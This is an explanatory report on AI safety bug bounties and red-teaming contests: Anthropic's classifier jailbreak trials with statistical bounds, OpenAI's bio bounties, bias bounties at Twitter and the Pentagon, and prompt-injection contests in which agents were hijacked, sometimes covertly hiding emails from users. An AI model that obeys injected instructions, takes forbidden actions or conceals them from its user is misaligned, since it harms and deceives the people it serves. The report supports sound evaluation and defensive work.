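Testers filed 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine contained more than six answers in that much detail. When the researchers required about as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report contained more than five answers, and no tester had more than six across all their reports. Rewards rose with the number of questions answered, so Anthropic still paid $95,000 in total.

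Some of these partial successes were probably worth less than their scores suggest, because paying testers by checklist encourages them to satisfy the checklist rather than get useful answers. Sharma and colleagues found that the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the grading, and that many of the answers were much less useful than those of an unguarded model.

The safeguards also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which few customers would accept. No one could jailbreak a filter that refused every request, so the trial showed that Anthropic could make jailbreaks hard to find, but not that it could do so in a usable product.

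One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a mistake in how it had connected the safeguards to the model, which let testers receive up to 128 more tokens (short pieces of text) after the output filter had detected harmful content. The researchers didn't count this as a defeat of the classifiers, which is fair if the aim is to measure only those. But an attacker can exploit a failure in any part of the system, so the count for the system as a whole was arguably one success instead of none.

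### What does a contest without a winner show?

Suppose that testers have the same small chance, λ, of finding a universal jailbreak in every hour of work. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then e^(−λ*T*). For 3,000 hours, this falls to 5% when λ is about 0.001:

e^(−0.001 × 3,000) ≈ 0.05

Assuming 3,000 hours of work, the trial therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. If the true rate were higher, a trial of this length would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Using the best estimate of 4,720 hours, the bound is about one per 1,600 hours. Counting the report that exploited the connection mistake as a success raises the 3,000-hour bound to one per 630 hours.

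The true rate could be far below this bound. But even one success per 1,000 hours would not be very reassuring. At that rate, 25 people working full-time for a week (1,000 hours in total) would have a 63% chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

The bigger problem is the assumption that every hour is equally likely to succeed, because testers differ enormously in skill. Suppose ten experts each need an average of 100 hours to find a universal jailbreak and nobody else could find one. If the experts together contributed only 150 of the 3,000 hours, the trial would still end without a winner about 22% of the time. Anthropic would then calculate a bound of one success per 1,000 hours, but an attacker as skilled as those experts would succeed ten times as often.

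A person who works for 16 hours may also achieve less than a sixteenth of what they would in 256 hours. The first trial averaged about 16 hours per active participant, or 26 using the best estimate. If it takes 30 hours to understand a safeguard well enough to defeat it, people who stop after 16 hours won't find anything, however many of them there are.

Hours spent repeating the same ideas also add little. Many testers start with published attacks, and the fiftieth person to try one learns almost nothing new. But if testers share a promising discovery, everyone's chance of success may rise suddenly. A formula with a constant rate can't represent either case.

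The bound applies only to the system that the crowd attacked. Because of the 44% refusal rate, Anthropic had to change its safeguards before it could use them, and a null result for the original system doesn't automatically carry over to the replacement.

### The public demonstration of February 2025

Sharma and colleagues also described an improved version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same research, reports that this version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% in an automated test of 10,000 machine-written prompts.

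Anthropic then ran a public demonstration from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The system was probably this improved version or close to it, although Anthropic gave no separate refusal rate for the demonstration. Anthropic reported 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so more people may have tried.

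At first there was no prize. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got through in the first five days, but four teams did in the last two:

- Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working together, passed all eight questions with the only jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be fully universal. They won the $20,000 prize.
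- Valen Tagliabue was the first to pass all eight questions, which won the $10,000 prize, but did not use a universal jailbreak.
- Hunter Senft-Grupp passed all eight with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. It worked on the last question only when the prompt already contained parts of the answer, and it needed substantial changes for some of the others.
- Andres Aldana also got detailed answers to all eight questions without a universal jailbreak.

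Anthropic gave Senft-Grupp and Aldana extra prizes to recognise their effort, bringing the total to $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* adds that the two teams without a universal or borderline method used several individual jailbreaks. Anthropic reported only that these teams' methods didn't meet the contest's criteria.

All four teams got detailed answers to every question, so the distinction matters less for the danger than for the prize. Needing a new method for some questions slows an attacker down and gives the developer more chances to notice, but the answers are just as harmful.

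The demonstration's result is compatible with the first trial's, though it might look much worse. If testers find one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours on average, a trial of 3,000 hours will end without a winner about 44% of the time. The first system could therefore have been no stronger than the second and passed its trial by luck.

The timing also suggests that the chance of success was not constant. If it had been, and testers had been equally active every day, the chance that all four teams would finish in the last two of seven days would be (2/7)^4, or about 0.7%. Testers probably learned as they went, and working through eight questions takes time. The prizes may also have attracted stronger testers from the third day on.

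Anthropic argues that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told testers immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the safeguards unchanged all week, while in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and repair the weakness. Both points are reasonable, but a real attacker isn't limited to seven days and doesn't have to report a success to Anthropic.

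The grader made a few mistakes, mostly by refusing to grade an answer. Anthropic found that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different result if graded again. It regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth, and the number of winners stayed at four.

### Later classifiers, from May 2025 to January 2026

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) invited testers to attack an unreleased update to the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program closed on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's announcement does not include results for either program.

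Some of the results may have appeared in January 2026 in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which reported tests of four systems. This is likely because HackerOne supported the testing and the oldest system guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as in the May program, but the paper doesn't link its figures to particular programs.

The oldest system classified the user's text and the model's answer separately. Testers found four universal jailbreaks for it and said they had spent an average of 27 hours on each. Anthropic then built an "exchange classifier", which evaluates each answer together with the question that prompted it. Testers found one universal jailbreak for this system, and it took 100 hours.

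Reading every conversation this way used about 50% more computing power than the older safeguards. Anthropic therefore added a first filter that needs less computing power. It screens all traffic and passes only suspicious conversations to the stronger filter. In the final, "production-grade" version, the first filter monitors the model's internal activity as the model writes.

| System | Testing effort | Universal jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
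|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | Over 3,000 hours | None, apart from the connection mistake | About 44% |
| February 2025 demonstration | About 3,700 hours | One, plus one borderline | Not published for the demonstration |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 queries | Four | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 queries | One | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 queries | None in the bounty; some by outside experts | 0.036% |
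| Production-grade system | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | None | 0.050% |

The fall in refusals is the clearest improvement. The first prototype refused around 4,400 of every 10,000 requests. The production-grade system would have refused five, based on a month in which Anthropic ran it on real traffic without letting it block anything. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the improved version of early 2025. A company can leave a filter like this switched on, which would have been impractical with the prototype.

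The evidence that the newest system is harder to defeat is weaker. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, which gives a 95% upper bound of about one per 580 hours, looser than the bound from the first trial. Even if the newest system were as easy to defeat as the demonstration, testers would find no universal jailbreak in about 63% of tests of this length.

Cunningham and colleagues also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that get the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. These are more common than universal jailbreaks, so they provide more data. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the system with separate classifiers, two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, five in 569,000 against the two-stage system, and one in 198,000 against the production-grade system.

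These results suggest improvement, but the counts are small. At the rate of the system with separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The newest system is probably better than that one, but its test alone doesn't prove it. Together, the three later systems had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the older system's rate, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance.

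The comparison is also imperfect because Anthropic changed the contest between systems. For the last two, it replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and marking schemes for practice, and raised the maximum reward to $35,000. It also paid less for attacks that answered fewer questions and more for especially detailed answers. The practice material should have helped testers find universal jailbreaks, while the lower partial rewards may have discouraged reports of weaker ones.

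Cunningham and colleagues' results for the two-stage system show that a bounty can be misleading when nobody wins it. Participants found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries, but Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty had found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The experts had skill, time or software that the participants lacked, and a determined attacker might have the same advantage.

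Testers in the first trial spent an average of 16 hours each, which also looks short given the later successes. Testers who defeated the separate classifiers needed 27 hours on average, and the person who defeated the exchange classifier needed 100. Anthropic would learn more from 20 skilled people spending 100 hours each than from 200 people spending 10 hours each, although both total 2,000 hours.

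A successful jailbreak may still leave the attacker with a worse model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 using very difficult science questions, and the model's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. Either attack would serve a novice badly if they couldn't recognise a wrong answer. But as the researchers acknowledge, the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's accuracy less.

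### Anthropic's continuing program

In Anthropic's permanent program on HackerOne, accepted testers get free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the same safeguards that customers face. Unlike in the first trial, the results therefore apply to a system that people actually use. Anthropic also uses the program to check whether its monitoring detects the attacks, because a jailbreak is less useful to a criminal if Anthropic quickly closes the account.

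The public learns much less from this program than from the demonstration. Testers may reveal that the program exists and that they take part. Without permission, they may not disclose the questions, details of the safeguards, or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic keeps the right to publish what testers submit, but its program page, dated March 2026, gives no results.

Anthropic has good reason to keep methods and questions secret, but not the number of successes. It has published such numbers before, though not always where most people would look. Its public summary of the newer classifiers mentions one universal jailbreak from its bounty program, while the technical paper reports four for the separate classifiers and another for the exchange classifier. Anyone who read only the summary would think the earlier safeguards held up better than they did.

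### OpenAI's contests

OpenAI's contests follow a similar design but are entirely private. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required one prompt that would get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety from a clean chat. Testing began on 29 July 2025. The next contest, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), began on 16 September and also required that the prompt not trigger moderation. This makes the test more realistic, because an attacker who triggers moderation risks losing the account before getting all the answers.

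The contest for GPT-5.5 covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. A result there might not apply to ChatGPT, where the safeguards could work differently. The contest became OpenAI's permanent program in July 2026. The program covered both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 until 27 July, and only GPT-5.6 after that.

| Program | Questions | Main reward | Published outcome |
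|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | Ten | $25,000 | None found |
| GPT-5, September 2025 | Ten | $25,000 | None found |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Five | $25,000, later $50,000 | None found |
| Permanent program, July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | None found |

OpenAI's announcements describe the rules and prizes but not how many people took part, how long they spent or whether anyone won. Testers can't supply these details, because their non-disclosure agreements cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. NDTV's July 2026 report gives no results from the earlier rounds either.

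The rule changes are also hard to interpret. OpenAI might have doubled the reward because nobody had won and it wanted people to try harder, or because somebody had won and it wanted to find the next weakness. Halving the number of questions might have made the contest easier, but the five new questions could be harder than the original ten.

The safeguards section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, gives no results from the bio bounties. It covers a month of testing by four private organisations, jailbreaks found by British government testers, and more than 700,000 hours of automated searching on graphics processors. The permanent program opened to GPT-5.6 on the day the report came out, so it had no results for that model yet, but OpenAI could have reported results for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5.

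The report does include a result for an automated attack. The best universal jailbreak that OpenAI found automatically succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first, and on none after the company strengthened its safeguards. Readers can see how serious the weakness was and whether the fix stopped that attack, without learning how to carry it out. OpenAI also acknowledges that any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, so admitting that a tester had found one would hardly contradict its public position.

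OpenAI could report the results of its bio bounties in the same way, including the number of active testers, the hours they spent, the most questions any tester got the model to answer and the number of universal jailbreaks found. It should also report how often the safeguards refused harmless biology questions during the contest, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether the filter is precise or also blocks many ordinary questions, such as a student's homework.

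## What have crowds found about biased outputs and hijacked agents?

Crowds have found that an image-cropping model at Twitter favored young, slim and light-skinned faces, and that a chatbot tested for the US Defense Department discriminated against pregnant women. In two large contests since 2025, they also got every model they attacked to break its rules while acting as an agent.

Bias is harder to prove than a hijack. Marta can prove her hijack with one action that a reviewer can reproduce, because an assistant should never send a user's email to a stranger. But a chatbot that recommends a man for a job may have picked the better candidate, so a tester can show bias only by comparing many outputs.

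### Twitter's image-cropping bounty

Twitter (now X) used to crop photos with a model that estimated where people would look first. In 2020 users complained that it favoured white faces over Black ones. Twitter's own study confirmed that the model treated people unequally, and in May 2021 the company began showing more photos uncropped, according to its *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

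That August, Twitter held a bias bounty, the earliest of the five that Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) found for *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*. Entrants had a week to study the model and its code and demonstrate a harm that Twitter's study had missed. They submitted their work through HackerOne. Each entrant chose which harm to demonstrate, explained why it mattered, supplied code that reproduced it and proposed a score.

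Four judges then graded the entries. Each entry started with points for its type of harm. Harm from ordinary photos earned more than harm that required a doctored image, and stereotyping earned more than economic damage. The judges multiplied these points according to the severity of the harm, the number of people affected, the quality of the evidence and the entrant's creativity, among other things.

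Bogdan Kulynych won the $3,500 first prize in Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty (The Next Web, 2021). AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* reports that he built a tool that altered faces to make the model less likely to crop them out. The changes that worked made faces younger, slimmer, lighter-skinned and more feminine. This is a good design because each altered photo can be compared with its original.

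The second-place entry showed that the model rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos, and the third-place entry showed that it favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Another winning entrant found that the model favoured emojis with lighter skin. According to 9to5Mac, Twitter linked to the code for every winning entry so other people could check the results.

Several entrants reported similar harms. An ordinary bounty would reject the later reports as duplicates, but a second report of bias can make the first more credible if it uses different photos or methods. The white-hair result supported Kulynych's finding about age in this way.

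The prizes came to $7,000, and about 25 participants received nothing. The Algorithmic Justice League, a group that studies harms from AI, objected that awarding extra points for the number of people affected discourages entrants from looking for harm to small groups, such as trans people. It also criticised Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores, so outsiders can't see how the rule worked. AlgorithmWatch praised the experiment but thought it fell far short of dealing with the harm algorithms cause. The cropping model was a fairly safe choice for Twitter, which had already admitted the problem and begun to phase the model out.

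### The Defense Department's bias bounty

The Defense Department's bounty opened on 29 January 2024 and was due to run until 27 February, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Bugcrowd and the software firm ConductorAI ran it. Testers looked for bias in an open-source language model by typing plausible military requests into a chat window. The rules defined bias as a disproportionate impact on a group that federal law protects. Anyone in the United States could enter, even without knowing how to code.

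Keith Hoodlet, a security professional, won first place and, writing as securingdev, described the contest in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings qualified for the main round. The winners received $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000, and under the rules, people who qualified were to receive $250. The top three prizes left $8,000 of the $24,000 budget, exactly enough to pay $250 to each of the other 32 qualifiers if all 35 places were filled.

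Hoodlet submitted 150 findings. The model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. When given proposals from several companies and information about their chief executives, it regularly chose companies led by men with traditional English names. It also favoured young men for medical research, even when Hoodlet told it to select a diverse group.

The judging frustrated him. Reviewers rejected some early findings because the model had hedged with words such as "might" or "likely", as when it called women "likely to be caretakers in the home". Other findings passed the reproduction check, but the client then decided, without explanation, that they didn't show bias. About a dozen accepted findings became "Not Applicable" after he asked for a higher priority. This is one contestant's account, and he also credits the organisers for attempting something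 new with no taxonomy to guide them.

The department said it might use the results for further research and policy recommendations, according to the launch announcement carried by MilitarySpot. Much less is public about the results. In its announcement, Bugcrowd quotes ConductorAI's founder calling the partnership "highly successful" but doesn't say how many people took part or how many findings were valid. Kucenko and colleagues could not open the document containing the scoring rules and found nothing about the second bounty the department had promised.

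The department also shared few details of the findings from a later exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI. The two organisations examined three language models for use in military medicine and found hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, including demographic bias, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported. A hospital considering one of those models can't tell from the announcement which patients the model might disadvantage, or by how much.

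### What a bias report has to prove

In one test, Hoodlet got the model to choose the same three of five people ten times in a row. A model choosing at random among the ten possible groups of three would repeat its first choice nine more times only once in a billion attempts, so the chance was far below the 0.06% upper limit Hoodlet gave.

But this rules out only chance. The model might always choose the three best-qualified people, or the first three on the list. A comparison is needed to show that it chose them because of a protected characteristic.

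Suppose a tester repeatedly asks a chatbot to choose between two candidates for officer training who have equally good records, one of whom is described as pregnant. The tester varies which record mentions the pregnancy and which candidate comes first. An unbiased model should choose the pregnant candidate about half the time. If the chatbot chooses her in only 30 of 100 pairs, that is strong evidence of bias, because an unbiased model would choose her 30 times or fewer in only about one in 25,000 such tests. Choosing her in 3 of 10 pairs is much weaker evidence, because an unbiased model would choose her three times or fewer about 17% of the time. A single rejection can't show that the model treats pregnant candidates differently, even if its wording is offensive.

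As with hijacks, the judge needs to see every result, not only the most striking one. Hoodlet lists 17 protected characteristics, from age to veteran status. If a tester runs ten pairs for each, an unbiased model still has about a 62% chance of choosing the protected candidate in two or fewer of them for at least one characteristic, assuming the tests are independent. The judge should therefore repeat any test that gives a striking result, using new pairs.

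Even a real difference may be too small to matter, so the judge also has to assess the harm. In a commercial assessment on Bugcrowd, the customer sets the severity scale and approves a finding before the tester gets paid. The company accused of bias therefore has a large say in whether the accusation is judged valid. A written standard, agreed before testing starts, would give the tester a basis for appeal.

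AI Village, a group that organises AI testing at the DEF CON hacker conference, tried such a standard in a bounty for flaws including bias. AI Village's *Rubric* assesses whether a report shows a violation of the model card, a document describing the model's intended behaviour and limits. Staff from two research institutes acted as the vendor, and AI Village told testers that a report would earn a bounty if it led to a change in the model's documentation. A violation of the model card is easier to judge than whether a model is "biased" in general, and the developer can correct the documentation much sooner than it can retrain the model. However, a developer could avoid most violations by promising very little in the model card.

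For models that make predictions, a judge can measure improvement instead. Kucenko and colleagues describe a framework by Globus-Harris and colleagues in which a tester identifies a group that a model serves badly and submits a better model for that group. The organiser checks the claim on data the tester hasn't seen, and can base the reward on the size of the group and the improvement. One simple version is:

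reward ∝ group's share of all cases × reduction in its error rate

The formula has the same weakness as Twitter's rule. Cutting errors from 30% to 20% for a group that makes up 5% of cases would score 0.5 percentage points, while cutting them from 60% to 20% for a group that makes up 0.5% would score only 0.2 points, although its members had been treated far worse. A company could correct for this by setting a minimum reward for any large error, whatever the size of the group.

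### The 2025 contest against AI agents

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes a month-long contest to attack agents built on 22 models. The contest ran on a website owned by the security company Gray Swan, and its sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, gave the agents simulated tools and hid the models' names. In one scenario, a patient tried to get an AI medical assistant to open another patient's records. Each scenario had its own definition of success. Automated judges first decided whether an attempt met it, and entrants could appeal to experts at the British and American government institutes.

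Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded. The researchers call all of these prompt injections, but in many of them the user was the attacker, as in a jailbreak. When participants planted the attack in outside material, they succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks. These rates are per session, not per attempt, so they aren't comparable with the 3.4%. Planted attacks were especially effective at making agents take forbidden actions.

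Attacks often carried over from one model to another. Zou and colleagues found that attacks that beat the more resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and that models from the same developer shared weaknesses. They also selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that were not in the contest. With one try per scenario, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten tries, the rate was close to 100% for most models. An ordinary attacker wouldn't do nearly as well at first, because the researchers used only attacks that had already worked, but once someone finds a good attack, others can easily reuse it.

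### Hijacks that the user doesn't notice

A newer contest on the same site required entrants to hide the hijack from its victim. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models using only attacks planted in outside material. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary.

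In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's reply from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. The program's check is more dependable because it compares a recorded action with a target, while the model's score is a judgment. The researchers based the pass mark for that score on earlier contests and didn't test it on their own data.

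| | Zou and colleagues | Dziemian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | About 3.4% | About 3.2% |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The similar success rates don't show that agents failed to improve, because the second contest used different models and a stricter definition of success.

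Attack success rates in the second contest ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5% rate could be a problem for a widely used agent, since attackers can keep trying. Success also varied widely between scenarios. Participants beat Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

These rates also partly reflect how people played. Participants chose which models to attack, and an attempt counted as a success only if they submitted it for judging. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages a real attacker usually lacks. But they couldn't adapt an attack over several turns. The researchers therefore advise against treating the rates as measures of how secure the models are in real use.

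Again, attacks that beat the strongest model were the most likely to work on others. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. The models' ranking depended somewhat on the test. Attacks in the contest succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but more of the replayed attacks worked on Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

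Some attacks that had worked on a model failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. A contest can count an attack that works once, but OpenAI's safety bounty requires a hijack to work at least half the time, so an attack that wins a contest prize might not earn a bounty.

### When to use a contest and when to use a disclosure program

Contests are better for comparing models because everyone works with the same scenarios and definitions of success, and the organisers record failures as well as successes. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, helped analyse the second contest and argues that such competitions give a better idea of how defences will hold up against real adversaries.

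A disclosure program sends the report of a flaw to the organisation that can repair it. Marta's report can lead to a fix in the assistant that people use today, but it doesn't show whether a competitor's assistant is safer. A platform's count of prompt injection reports doesn't show this either, because the count rises when more companies accept such reports or more testers look for them, and it leaves out failed attempts.

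| Question | Contest | Disclosure program |
|---|---|---|
| Which of several models best resists the same attacks? | Yes, for the scenarios tested | No |
| Does a model treat two groups differently? | Yes, if entries include a fair comparison | Yes, if the report includes one |
| Can an attacker hijack the product people use now? | Only if the contest tests that product | Yes, for the reported flaw |
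| Did the repair work? | Only if organisers test it again | Yes, if the owner retests it |
| How often do criminals use the attack? | No | Only if the owner checks its records |

Refusing a report also has more consequences in a disclosure program than in a competition. AI Village's *Prior Events & GRT2* points out that competition organisers are finished once they award the prizes, and don't have to justify themselves to everyone who lost. A bounty program has to justify its refusals. Bugcrowd has a fund to pay testers whom a customer should have paid, and may remove a customer that causes too many of these payments. AI Village considers the need to justify refusals a reason for Google and Microsoft to be cautious about accepting bias reports, since outsiders find bias hard to prove. The distinction isn't absolute, because the 2025 agent contest allowed appeals.

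Contests can be more efficient than individual reports when many models share a weakness. Longpre and colleagues note that a tester who finds such a flaw has to report it to each developer separately. After the second agent contest, Gray Swan gave the participating developers the attacks on their own models and gave the British and American institutes the full data. The developers could then look for a common cause across hundreds of examples, although the contest didn't require them to fix anything.

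Gray Swan held further rounds through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI developer Reflection. The report also describes a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against production agents, meaning the model and the software that connects it to its tools. Testing production agents should give a better picture of the risk to users than a contest with simulated tools.

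## Are testers legally protected, and who else learns of what they find?

Companies usually promise not to take legal action against testers who follow their program's rules. In AI testing, though, that promise often covers attacks on the software around a model but not attempts to make the model itself misbehave. The rules also tend to let the company decide whether anyone else may hear about a flaw that a tester finds.

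Suppose Marta reports her hijack, then jailbreaks the same assistant into writing a program that steals passwords. She may have less legal protection for the jailbreak than for the hijack, even though the jailbreak only produced text in her own session.

### What a tester risks

Marta's most likely loss is her account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibit jailbreaks and other ways of bypassing safeguards. Developers wrote these terms to deter criminals, but the terms also let them close a researcher's account without giving a reason.

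The researchers knew of accounts suspended during good-faith work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had found what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem". Without refunds, such suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. A professional tester who loses an account also can't do other work on that company's models.

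Some researchers respond by choosing less sensitive subjects, or by studying Meta's Llama models, which they can run on their own computers without risking suspension. These observations come from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway, so they can't show how many others the terms deterred.

A lawsuit is less likely but more frightening. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, lets a company sue someone who accesses its computers without authorisation or exceeds their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical measures protecting copyrighted work, and a developer might argue that its safeguards are such measures. How either law applies to a jailbreak is unsettled. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI tried to get the case dismissed by alleging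 that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking, so at least one developer has been willing to make that argument, though a court might not accept it.

A company's promise not to sue also doesn't prevent prosecution. Breaking the copyright law can be a crime if done wilfully and for private financial gain. A bounty hunter works for money, so clear permission arguably matters more to her than to an academic. Some material is illegal whatever the tester's motive. With child sexual abuse images, even keeping the evidence for a report may be an offence.

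### Why an ordinary promise may not cover a jailbreak

In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. It defined this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. Marta's hijack easily fits this definition, but her jailbreak fits it poorly because she used the assistant much as any customer would, and getting it to write the program may reveal a safety problem rather than a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said the department's language doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

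Promises from companies can have the same gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers technical vulnerabilities in the company's websites and applications. It excludes red teaming, adversarial testing of models, and problems with the content of prompts and responses. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks and gives an email address for them, but its promise not to sue covers only research that follows the policy. Testers outside its private jailbreak program therefore have no clear protection for finding the jailbreaks that Anthropic invites them to report.

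### What researchers asked developers to promise

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two commitments to close this gap. One is a legal safe harbor, in which a developer would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive any terms that forbid it, and not claim copyright violations over bypassed safeguards. The safe harbor would cover any behaviour that the developer's usage policy prohibits, including jailbreaks. The developer would also no longer decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith.

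Under a technical safe harbor, the developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer a transparent appeal and restore accounts it had suspended wrongly. This is harder to deliver because a tester's prompts look much like a criminal's. The researchers suggest that universities or non-profits could vet people in advance, give them traceable access, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, the developer could review suspensions afterwards, ideally with independent help.

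Vetting would help more when time is short, because a tester in a one-week contest gains little from getting her account back a month later. However, vetting could favour people with the right connections, especially if the developer chooses only a few partner institutions.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Under the proposal, only people who obeyed the law and the disclosure rules would qualify for protection, and a court could check this afterwards. Checking afterwards works well for lawsuits but less well for decisions about accounts, because people who have already obtained dangerous answers keep them even if they are later found to have broken the rules.

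Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection. Three had gone beyond security research:

- OpenAI extended its safe harbor after reading an early draft of the proposal. A 2024 copy of OpenAI's Bugcrowd page promises protection for "model issues research".
- Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, allowed stress testing and adversarial attacks if testers disclosed what they found appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise.
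- Anthropic opened its jailbreak bounty after the proposal appeared, though the timing alone doesn't show that the proposal was the reason.

### HackerOne's AI safe harbor, clause by clause

On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) introduced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. The company had offered a similar promise for ordinary software since 2022.

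The organisation first declares that it considers good-faith AI research authorised, which matters because liability under the anti-hacking law depends on authorisation. Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, the promises that follow apply to research on a system the organisation owns or controls, if the tester reports it while the program is active. Read strictly, this excludes someone who spends a week trying jailbreaks and finds nothing to report. HackerOne probably didn't intend that, and one extra sentence in the statement would resolve the ambiguity.

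One of the organisation's three promises is to exempt the research, "on a limited basis", from any terms of service that would interfere with it. Marta's jailbreak would then no longer count as a breach of the terms, but an automatic filter could still lock her out, and the organisation doesn't promise to keep her account open or restore it.

Next, the organisation promises not to sue or report her, even if she bypassed technical measures that protect the system. This deals directly with the copyright law. Finally, if somebody else takes legal action against her, the organisation will make it known that she acted in good faith, provided she asks and it has the information, but it doesn't offer to pay her lawyer.

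The definition of good-faith research on AI systems is broader than the one for software. It covers "using" an AI system as well as accessing it, and looking for an "unintended outcome", which would include a biased answer or a jailbreak, as well as a flaw or vulnerability. But it is narrower about what testers may use their findings to protect. The software promise covers a whole class of devices or services, while the AI version refers to the safety of "the AI system, or those who use such AI system". A tester who wants to warn a competitor about a shared flaw, or protect people who never use the product, might prefer the older software wording.

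HackerOne says that conduct that may fall outside the definition includes withholding findings until somebody pays, causing unnecessary damage, extracting sensitive data, and copying a system to build a competing product. Marta can claim a bounty after she reports her hijack, but she can't demand the money first. Her page sends emails out of an inbox, but she wrote them herself.

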